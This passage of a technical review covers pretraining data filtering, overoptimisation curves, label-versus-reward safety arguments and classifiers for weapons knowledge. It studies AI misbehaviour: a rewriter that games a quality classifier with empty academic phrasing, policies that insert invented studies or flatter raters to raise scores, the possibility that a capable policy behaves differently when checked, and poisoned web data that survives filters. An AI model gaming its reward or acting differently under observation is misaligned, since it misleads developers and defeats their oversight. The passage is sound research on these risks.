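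Other recent experiments also suggest that selecting only the highest-scoring documents is not enough. In *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025), subsets of top-scoring documents consistently did worse than samples from a broader range of scores. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that, with a corpus containing many near-duplicates, a model trained on the top 20% by quality was worse after long training than one trained on everything. In *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), selecting for variety alone gained about half a point over random sampling, while selecting for both quality and variety gained about 1.5 points and also beat quality filtering. All three studies propose selection methods that account for variety, so the researchers had some reason to look for cases where selecting by score alone does badly,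 but the results agree with Gao's.

### Training on the unfiltered web

The strongest challenge to strict filtering comes from Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and compared training on all of it with training on what each of five filters kept. A filter for English kept 28% of the sample, one for repetitive text 45%, and one that requires a few common English words 50%. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and DCLM's full process, which includes its quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models of various sizes, repeating the text many times, for as long as each model kept improving or as their budget allowed.

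At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the whole sample never looked likely to catch up with most of the models trained on filtered data. From 330 million parameters upward, it overtook all five filtered-data models after enough training, and sooner at larger sizes. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the whole sample achieved the best result overall.

DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model that size. The team therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results, though it contained nearly seven times as much text. The experiments also mainly concern developers who have far more compute than data.

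The models also tolerated text much worse than ordinary web pages. The researchers added documents with their words in random order, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. They suggest this may be because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. Adding strings of random letters did little harm to larger models.

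To estimate when this would matter in practice, the team used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models with up to 7 billion parameters, comparing unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text after about one pass over the smallest sample, but took about ten passes over the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest recent pretraining runs (around $5\times10^{26}$). Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, but both extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the team tested.

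The researchers accept that some text can do harm. For example, they expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents state it. As with a dialect's share of the corpus, filtering raises the share of text that supports the right answer only if the filter keeps a larger fraction of the right text than of the wrong text. The team had a language model check web documents that matched exam questions. For astronomy, it found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the answer and 0.14 that contradicted it, so about 94% of the documents that took a side were right. A filter that keeps a tenth of each kind leaves that share at 94% but removes nine tenths of the evidence. Quality classifiers may often behave much like this, since Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news.

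These results measure how well the models predict text and, less precisely, how well they do on a few easy benchmarks. The loss is averaged over two filtered web corpora and a collection of synthetic text. Nobody measured whether the models trained on unfiltered text wrote more abuse, gave more dangerous advice or leaked more private details.

Harmful behaviour would probably turn out differently. The researchers suggest that a large enough network can handle bad text with parts of itself that don't interfere with what it learned from good text, which would explain why junk stops hurting its predictions elsewhere. But a network that keeps abuse separate has still learned to write it, and the right prompt could presumably bring it out. More capacity prevents interference but doesn't reduce the model's tendency to imitate its training text.

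### Choosing a threshold

How strict a filter should be depends partly on compute, even when nobody has to repeat any text. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. Keeping 3% worked best in small training runs, and 10% was best at around $10^{22}$ operations. They predict that 30% would be best beyond $10^{23}$. If $C$ is the number of operations, their formula for the best percentage to keep is

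$$F(C)=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

Ten times as much compute therefore calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much text. If the formula held all the way, the share to keep would reach 100% at about $4\times10^{25}$ operations, far below the $10^{30}$ that Mohri's team predicts. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the formula may fail near 100%. The two figures also refer to different pools, since Mizrahi and colleagues started from cleaned and deduplicated text, and Mohri's team started from nearly raw web pages in every language.

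However, when Nait Saada and colleagues varied compute and strictness with ordinary quality classifiers, they found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect the results differ because Mizrahi and colleagues relied on extrapolation. But their own models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so a gradual trend could have been hard to see.

Limited data is a more dependable reason to relax a filter. A developer who keeps a fraction $k$ of a pool of $P$ tokens and trains on $D$ tokens uses each kept document $D/(kP)$ times. The pool that Mizrahi and colleagues used has 6.3 trillion tokens, so keeping 10% leaves 630 billion, and training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 24 passes. As a rule of thumb, text loses most of its extra value after about four passes. To stay within four, the developer would have to keep about 60% of that pool, but only 1.6% of a pool with 240 trillion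 tokens. The same strict percentage can therefore work for one developer and cause too much repetition for another, even if both use the same model and classifier.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that repetition can outweigh the benefit of strict filtering in models that match images with captions. Keeping only the best 10% of 128 million pairs gave a clear advantage early in training, but after about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each remaining pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. Language models may tolerate repetition differently, and the German experiments in *Repetition over Diversity* favoured a small, strictly filtered set. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) places current pretraining between unlimited data and unlimited compute, so developers can't safely ignore the limits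 on either.

The third consideration is what the developer wants the model to do. Mizrahi and colleagues found that training on unfiltered data took about ten times as much compute to match their selection on ARC-Easy, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They think filtering helps most when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents. When they selected text to resemble ten standard benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 66.5 on those benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on text chosen by DCLM's filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the first model scored 44.2 and the second 46.3. A developer who tested only on the first ten would have thought the new filter was better in general.

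The best threshold for filtering harmful text can be stricter than the one that gives the lowest loss. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the strictest toxicity filter reduced toxic continuations further but made the model worse at predicting harmless text. Whether to accept that result depends on how much the developer minds toxic output and how well later training could prevent it, so it can't be decided from a curve of loss against compute. Developers can at least filter for toxicity and quality separately. The Apertus team did this, so it could have relaxed the quality filter to get more data without readmitting the toxic pages.

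## Labelling data compared with rewarding behaviour

Researchers have studied Goodhart's law in language models mostly through reinforcement learning. A model, usually called the policy, writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A developer could instead use the same imperfect scorer to label pretraining text, and some people who work on AI safety think labelling is much safer.

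To illustrate their reasoning, suppose a scorer's one known fault is that it gives its highest scores to health articles that end with a list of studies, whether or not the studies exist. Suppose also that about one web page in 10,000 ends with a list of invented studies.

### The argument for labelling

A model trained on labelled text learns to imitate the text that goes with each label. When someone asks it for *good* text, it produces a typical sample, because it wasn't trained to find text that would score higher. It would therefore include invented studies about as often as the pages labelled *good* do. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to keep raising its score, so if invented studies reliably raise the score, the policy may end up adding them to every answer.

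Labelling data is also an easier task for a scorer than rewarding behaviour. The scorer only has to be accurate on the documents in the corpus, it can be slow, and people can check a sample of its labels. A scorer used as a reward has to be accurate on anything the policy might write, and training steers the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. As the policy becomes more capable, it gets harder to build a scorer with no faults that the policy can find.

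Supporters of labelling add that errors in labelled data carry over to the model's behaviour in proportion. If 1% of the text labelled *good* is bad, the model should behave badly about 1% of the time, and a developer could catch many of those cases by having several models check one another. They also think labelling could replace rewards altogether. A developer would turn the reward into a yes-or-no judgement of whether a behaviour is good enough, apply it to a large set of examples, and train a model to imitate the ones that pass.

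The contrast between imitating and maximising holds for a perfect learner, but it can make reinforcement learning sound more deliberate than it is. A policy doesn't normally see the scorer or plan how to fool it. Training reinforces whatever scored well among the answers the policy wrote, so it can't reinforce a trick that never appears in them. Imitation also copies the raters' mistakes. If people prefer flattering answers, a model trained on the answers they labelled *good* will learn to flatter, even without any search for high scores.

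The claim about proportion is the weakest part of the argument, because errors cluster. If most pages about one herbal remedy cite invented trials, a model will usually cite invented trials when someone asks about that remedy, however clean the rest of the corpus is. A small share can also have a large effect, as in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, where replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples made the model abandon its charter most of the time.

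Labelling data cannot fully replace rewards, because some abilities have no examples to label. For instance, there are no records of superhuman play for a new board game, but reinforcement learning can produce them by trial and error. Developers who want abilities like this will probably use reinforcement learning after pretraining, even if they labelled their pretraining data, and it could undo some of the effect of the labels.

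### Measuring how far a score moves a model

The two approaches are closer mathematically than this argument suggests. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $p$ is the original model's distribution, $\pi$ the policy's and $r$ the reward, training then maximises

$$E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

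The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. We compute it by working out how many times more probable each text written by the policy has become, then averaging the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

The optimal policy under this objective has the distribution $p(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$, which a perfect learner would also reach in reward-weighted pretraining. Labels and rewards can therefore in principle produce the same model, but in practice they usually differ in strength. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity weighting, with $\beta=1$, favoured the least toxic sentence over the most toxic by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. With $\beta=0.05$, the maximum would be $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

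Filtering has a particularly simple KL divergence. Every surviving document becomes $1/k$ times as probable, so the average logarithm is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\ln\frac{1}{k}$$

A filter that keeps 5% of the text moves the distribution by 3.0 nats, and one that keeps 1% moves it by 4.6.

The closest equivalent for a finished model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence from the original model is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 100 answers selects a little less strongly than keeping the best 1% of documents, because the best of 100 random answers isn't always in the top 1%.

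| Selection | Filter that keeps this share | Best-of-$n$ sampling | Most that a text's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1.4 nats | 0.6 nats | 4 times |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 1.4 nats | 10 times |
| 1 in 20 | 3.0 nats | 2.0 nats | 20 times |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 3.6 nats | 100 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 5.9 nats | 1,000 times |

### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores gold. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then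 they optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gold score at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. At 25 nats, the gold score returns to its starting value. The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted to tests with up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

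Reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping training early, since policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at a given distance from the original model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, it grows roughly as

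$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

Once $K$ is well above $\ln M$, moving further from the original model gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, both for best-of-$n$ sampling and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the smallest reward models, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. Extra data therefore improves a reward slowly, since going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 9%.

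The 4.6 nats of a 1% filter aren't comparable with the figures on these curves, so the curves can't show whether such a filter is too strict. The curves measure the change in a model's answers to a given prompt, while the filter's figure measures the change in a whole collection of documents, much of which may come from removing spam and foreign-language pages that an assistant would never write. Even within the 2022 study, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against using KL divergence to compare methods.

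Still, two results weaken the idea that labelled data is safe from overoptimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves only selection, with no training, and its gold score also fell eventually. Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO, for example, can train on a fixed set of labelled pairs, but it widens the gap in likelihood between better and worse answers rather than simply imitating the better ones, and it can keep doing so after the better ones are already likely. So a fixed dataset protects a model from overoptimisation only if the model is learning to imitate it.

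### The limit on what a filter can amplify

The strongest reason to think filtering is safer is a limit on how common it can make any kind of text. Let $q$ be the share of the original text that belongs to some type $T$, such as pages with invented studies. In the worst case, every one of those pages passes the filter, so their share afterwards is

$$\frac{P(T\text{ and passes})}{k}\le\frac{q}{k}$$

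If the fault that most raises a classifier's score occurs in 0.01% of pages and the filter keeps 1% of pages, at most 1% of the kept pages can have that fault. Best-of-100 sampling has the same hundredfold limit, because it can select an answer with the fault only if the model writes one, and 100 attempts make that at most 100 times as likely as a single attempt.

The limit offers little protection if the filter is extremely strict. In the spam example from the previous section, one page in a thousand was spam and the developer kept only 0.2% of the text. The limit was therefore 50%, and spam did make up half of the kept text.

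Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit, because KL divergence is an average. A policy can stay close to the original model on average while making one kind of answer thousands of times as common. Suppose invented studies appear in 0.01% of a model's answers and score far above everything else, while all other answers score about the same. If a share $s$ of the new policy's answers contain invented studies, it has moved by

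$$s\ln\frac{s}{q}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

Setting this to 4.6 nats, the same distance as for a filter that keeps 1%, gives $s\approx0.57$, so the policy could invent studies in 57% of its answers. The limit for the filter is 1%.

Training in rounds also lets a policy produce text that hardly existed before, whereas a filter can only select from what people or other models have already written. After each update, the policy samples its next answers from a distribution that has already shifted towards high scores. If every round made some habit ten times as common, a habit found in one answer in a billion would appear in one in ten after eight rounds. The policy can also combine features that no web page had combined, such as invented studies and a made-up endorsement from the reader's own doctor.

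Conditional training has a looser limit than filtering because the limit applies to each segment separately. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, *good* marked roughly the safest 5% of sentences, so asking for a *good* sentence can make any particular sentence up to 20 times as probable. If a developer asks for ten *good* sentences in a row, and each would otherwise have a 5% chance of being *good*, the limit is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. The KL divergence is 30 nats, three times that of the largest best-of-$n$ test in the 2022 study. The real figures would be much lower because clean sentences tend to follow one another. But a long text that repeats the fault that scores best in every sentence could still go from almost nonexistent to fairly common.

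These limits apply to a perfect learner, but a real network may extrapolate from its labels. In the toxicity experiment, the network seemed to extend the effect of *good* beyond what its training data justified. Numerical labels make extrapolation easier, because a user can ask for a higher score than any training document had. The data don't determine what the network should write in that case. It might well exaggerate whatever distinguished the high-scoring documents, and labelling would then begin to resemble maximising the score.

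### Turning a data filter into a reward

The limit also depends on the scorer judging text that nobody wrote to score well. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. It trains a small language model to rewrite ordinary web pages, so that developers short of good text can reuse pages a quality filter would have dropped.

The rewriter has 1 or 4 billion parameters and learns by reinforcement learning. Most of its reward comes from raising a page's quality score, and the rest from keeping the page's meaning, format and approximate length. The quality score comes from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rates text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and then gives an overall mark.

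DataMan isn't very good at selecting pages, so it may seem an odd choice. Yu and Xiong used different scorers to pick 7.2 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| How they chose the pages | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| At random | 25.0 |
| DataMan | 25.6 |
| DCLM's quality classifier | 28.6 |

But when they used DCLM's classifier as the quality reward, its score rose quickly and then levelled off. The rewriter had learned to write in an academic tone, which is enough to get a high score from a classifier whose only features are words and pairs of words. One of the original pages listed five facts about Gallipoli, including the year of the attack and the number of dead from each country. The rewritten page begins with a statement that the text "outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli". It mentions a "detailed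 account of the casualties" but gives no figures.

Yu and Xiong also tried rewarding the rewriter for each page's measured effect on a partly trained model. In principle, this effect is closer to what a developer wants than any judgement of the text. But the rewriter never learned to raise that score and eventually stopped rewriting. Yu and Xiong concluded that "a useful metric for data selection may not be an appropriate reward".

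The evidence for gaming is a training curve and a case study, so it doesn't show how much training on the academic-sounding pages would harm a model. The classifier failed as a reward but was the best of the scorers at choosing among existing pages, presumably because few of those pages contain claims about their own significance but no facts.

DataMan worked better as a reward, possibly because 13 criteria are harder to game than a preference for certain words. It still needed the other rewards, because without them its score rose quickly while the rewritten pages drifted away from their originals. For example, the Gallipoli list became a long essay that gives May 19, 1915 as the start of the operation, although the landings were on April 25.

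The loss of faithfulness also made the text less useful for training. A 400-million-parameter model averaged 18.9 on benchmarks when trained only on original pages. It averaged 19.5 when half the text came from the unfaithful rewriter, and 21.7 when that half came from the rewriter with all four rewards. At 2.8 billion parameters, adding rewritten pages raised the average from 35.4 to 36.7.

Even the successful rewriter isn't entirely faithful. In its version of the Gallipoli page, the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", a detail that isn't in the original. One such addition does little harm, but a rewriter that processes billions of pages could add similar plausible details to many of them.

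Yu and Xiong did use DCLM's classifier in the final system, to choose which rewritten pages to keep. It hadn't served as the reward, so the rewriter had no chance to learn its weaknesses. The rewritten pages scored far higher than the originals. The cutoff for the top tenth was about 0.018 in the original pool and more than 0.2 in the rewritten one. The benchmark results suggest that some of that rise was a real improvement.

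### Text written for the filter

Website owners can act as the rewriter, like the vitamin company that tests its adverts on a public quality classifier. The filter's limit still applies, but to a share that the company has raised by publishing more pages. Deliberate attacks are possible too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planted web text can survive quality filters and that its effect partly outlasts fine-tuning. They warn that repair may require retraining from scratch.

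Ordinary use of language models could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. People publish model-written text, developers collect and filter it, and the next models learn from what passes. Mohri expects the share of AI-generated text in Common Crawl to grow. If a filter favours some fault in this text, each generation of models can pass on more of that fault than the last.

A worst-case calculation shows when that gets out of hand. Let $g$ be the share of web text that the previous generation of models wrote, $s_t$ the share of that generation's training text with the fault, and $q$ the share of human text with it. If the models reproduce the fault exactly as often as they saw it, and every faulty page passes the filter, the next training set has a share of

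$$s_{t+1}=\frac{g\,s_t+(1-g)\,q}{k}$$

The share levels off as long as $g$ is smaller than $k$. If the filter keeps 10% of the text, models write 5% of the web, and 0.01% of human pages have the fault, the share levels off at about 0.19%. If models write 20% of the web instead, the share more than doubles with each generation until the fault is everywhere. With a stricter filter, this runaway growth starts at a lower level of AI-written text. If the filter keeps 1%, it starts when models write only a little more than 1% of the web.

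Real filters would reject some of the faulty pages, and post-training changes what models write, so growth should be slower than this. But when a developer repeatedly generates text, scores it and trains on the best, the previous model's text makes up much more of the pool than it does of the web. With $g=1$ and $k=0.1$, a fault that starts in 0.01% of the text could spread to all of it in four rounds. Repeating these rounds is close to reinforcement learning, even if each one looks like ordinary filtering.

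### Whether filters favour text written by models

The feedback loop is most worrying if filters score AI-written text above human text, and their training data gives some reason to expect this. Half of the good examples for DCLM's classifier came from a synthetic collection. For one of the two quality classifiers in *GneissWeb* (2025), a web corpus from IBM, the good examples were synthetic documents, along with pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is trained to reproduce a language model's ratings, so if that model rates its own style highly, the classifier could too.

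Older evidence shows that language models can prefer text written by models. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products using two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description in up to 88% of cases, while human research assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions in only 28%. For scientific abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%, so GPT-4 may simply have written good abstracts. The human comparison was small, and choosing a product is rather different from rating a web page's educational value.

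Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that language models wrote about the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and put them through typical pretraining filters. The filters kept the most text from human commenters and from a group of models from several companies, in which each model had a different theme to write about. The filters removed more of the text from a single model.

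Human and AI-written comments received about the same educational scores. On a general quality score, text from models without assigned themes clustered in the middle, while human text was more spread out. A filter with a low threshold might therefore favour text from those models, while one that keeps only the highest-scoring text might favour human text.

These results probably make human text look a little better than it is, because spam, duplicates and toxic comments had already been removed from it. Some of the filters also check for repetition, which a single model produces a lot of. Comments are also an unusual test, since models are more likely to fill the web with articles and product pages.

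*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a more hostile kind of generated text, from tools that some website owners use to waste AI crawlers' time or spoil training data. The researchers read 322 documents from one of these tools, Poison Fountain, and found faults such as invented facts or broken logic in 68% of them, although the documents looked like normal text and code. A classifier that judges mainly by wording could easily miss such faults. Overall, the evidence suggests that filters aren't a dependable way to keep out AI-written text, and that varied output passes more easily than the output of a single model. It doesn't show that filters generally prefer AI-written text.

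### Errors that appear late

A reward can do more damage than a filter, but its effects are often easier to notice. The developer can read a policy's answers during training, stop when they start to get worse, and collect new human comparisons of the answers it now writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that, under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance in $m$ stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\ln m$ to the final gold score. If a run still goes wrong, the developer can restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

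Labelling errors occur before there is a model to observe. When the finished model misreads a dialect or invents studies, the cause could be any of several filters, the mixture of sources, or a later stage of training. No single document causes the problem, so the developer can't find the mistake by looking for one bad label. To test a suspected cause properly, the developer has to train again on different data, and correcting it in pretraining means repeating the most expensive stage.

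The failures of reinforcement learning may not always be visible, though. A list of invented studies that fools the scorer may also fool the person reviewing the answers. A more capable policy might even behave differently when it detects that someone is checking. The OpenAI team didn't expect its 2022 models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward. It warned that its formulas might fail for models that were, a warning that is more relevant now than it was then.

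A corpus, unlike a policy, stays the same while people inspect it. The filter's limited amplification even makes some faults easier to find. Someone who reads 1,000 random pages from the unfiltered web would probably see none with invented studies. If a strict filter has raised their share to 1%, the same reader would see about ten. Text that the filter wrongly removed is harder to notice because it is no longer in the corpus, so the developer has to think to look through the rejected pages.

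The limit stops a filter from making a bad kind of text more than $1/k$ times as common, but it doesn't stop the filter from removing a good kind completely. The harm to dialects and to frank discussion of health comes from scores that are too low, so the argument that labelling is safer doesn't cover it. A reward may do less harm here. A policy that starts from a base model trained on a dialect can become less likely to use the dialect and still understand it, while a model whose corpus never contained the dialect won't have learned it at all. The case for labelling is therefore strongest when a scorer's worst mistakes are to overrate rare kinds of bad text, and when neither the people nor the models who write the text have learned what kinds of text it scores highly.

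## Measuring and reducing errors in the scores

Labelling errors are expensive to correct after pretraining, so developers have good reason to look for them beforehand. They usually test the classifier on labelled documents, but good results can be misleading.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier looks for harmful text. Its recall, $R$, is the share of the harmful text that it flags. Its precision, $P$, is the share of the flagged text that is harmful. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

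$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If a share $b$ of the text is harmful, and the classifier flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless text, then

$$P=\frac{bR}{bR+(1-b)f}$$

For example, suppose 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is harmful, and a filter has 94% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text.

| | Harmful tokens | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
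| In the corpus | 50 billion | 9,950 billion |
| Removed | 47 billion | 99.5 billion |
| Kept | 3 billion | 9,850.5 billion |

The filter's precision is about 32% and its F1 is 0.48. On a test set where half the text is harmful, the same filter would have 99% precision and an F1 of 0.96.

A precision of 32% may still be acceptable, because filtering cuts the harmful share of the corpus from 0.5% to 0.03% and removes only 1% of the harmless text. But false positives tend to cluster in text that resembles harmful text. If they all came from a subject that makes up 2% of the harmless text, the filter would remove half of that subject.

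The 3 billion tokens that the filter misses matter little if the aim is a more polite model, but they could matter a lot if they contain instructions for making weapons. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories.

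The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had low precision. It was meant to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon, and it dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. On scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, it had 98% recall and 58% precision. With web pages added to the test, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. But the added pages all came from documents the list had flagged, so this test couldn't reveal harmful web pages that the list had missed.

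The list removed 8.4% of documents in the pretraining corpus. When the team re-checked those documents with a classifier and removed only the ones that scored above 0.5, the share of the corpus removed fell to 0.9%. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the documents the list removed was the kind it was meant to catch.

Even so, the false positives did little measurable harm. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the text left after filtering with the list averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for a model trained without filtering. On a test of the unwanted biology, the filtered model scored 35% and the unfiltered model 43%, where guessing scores 25%. Tice and colleagues also accepted many false positives in their keyword filter for text about AI, because they wanted to miss as little of that text as possible. They thought such a filter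 was probably unsuitable for a production model.

### Anthropic's pretraining filter

The classifier with the best test score doesn't always make the best filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier:

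- a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of what counts as harmful
- a much smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a pair of models, one of them specialised in weapons text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the other
- fastText
- a list of dangerous names

The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of that model without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons. On these documents, the large prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned classifier had 0.94. The team used the small one because running the large one over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

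These scores are weak evidence about real web pages because every test document was a model's answer to an exam question, and the large classifier was judging text from the same model. Chen and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. One model, trained on data from a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the large prompted one, did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that the small model had learned distinctions from labelled examples that a written description didn't capture.

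The small classifier worked better on its own. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant drop. The effect is real, but the unfiltered model's accuracy on weapons questions was already low.

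Anthropic's filter targeted dangerous knowledge, which is easier to specify than a broad preference. Experts can probably agree more easily on whether a page explains how to grow a pathogen than on whether it is offensive or well written. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports an F1 of only 75% for a classifier trained to copy a language model's ratings of low, medium or high quality. The two tests are too different to compare strictly, but a high F1 for a weapons filter is no reason to expect the same from a quality or toxicity classifier.

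### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing less text at a time can reduce the damage from false positives. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

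The researchers needed a label for every token, so they started with the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the language model Gemma 2 9B. Other language models described the features and picked out those related to medicine, which left 600 after quality checks. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so it could cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. When training a model on the corpus, they either stopped it from learning to predict the medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

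At the same loss on medical text, 521-million-parameter models trained this way had lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, ordinary training matched the medical loss of the model trained with placeholders using about 1/7,000 of the compute. It needed about 1/30 of the compute to match the model trained with document filtering.

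The document classifier had a higher F1 on web text than the token classifier (0.94 compared with 0.89). The two scores measure performance on different tasks, but a developer who chose the filter with the higher F1 would have picked the worse one.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the token labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold, which flags more text and so raises recall but reduces precision. Suppose a lower threshold in the 10-trillion-token example raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The filter then misses 0.5 billion harmful tokens instead of 3 billion, but it removes about 500 billion harmless ones and its precision drops to 9%. In the experiments, larger models could still learn most of the other subjects from the remaining text, although stricter filtering made every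 model somewhat worse.

Strict filtering works well for knowledge that a developer wants to remove almost completely. It works less well for toxicity, because stricter filtering makes a classifier's bias against a dialect more damaging.

Shilov and colleagues reduce the effect of classifier errors by leaving flagged documents in the corpus but letting them change only a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Harmful documents that the classifier missed also changed mainly the reserved part. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but it slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

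### Correcting biased labels

If the labels are biased, a classifier that copies them more accurately will only reproduce the bias better. Researchers can correct the labels or train the classifier to rely less on the bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared the two approaches on 86,000 tweets.

One debiasing method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that is given only the probable dialect of each tweet. The simple model learns what dialect alone can predict, which pushes the main classifier to learn from other features. Another method trains the classifier only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a first classifier.

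To correct labels, researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into White-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated its rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. The table shows how often the resulting classifiers flagged different tweets.

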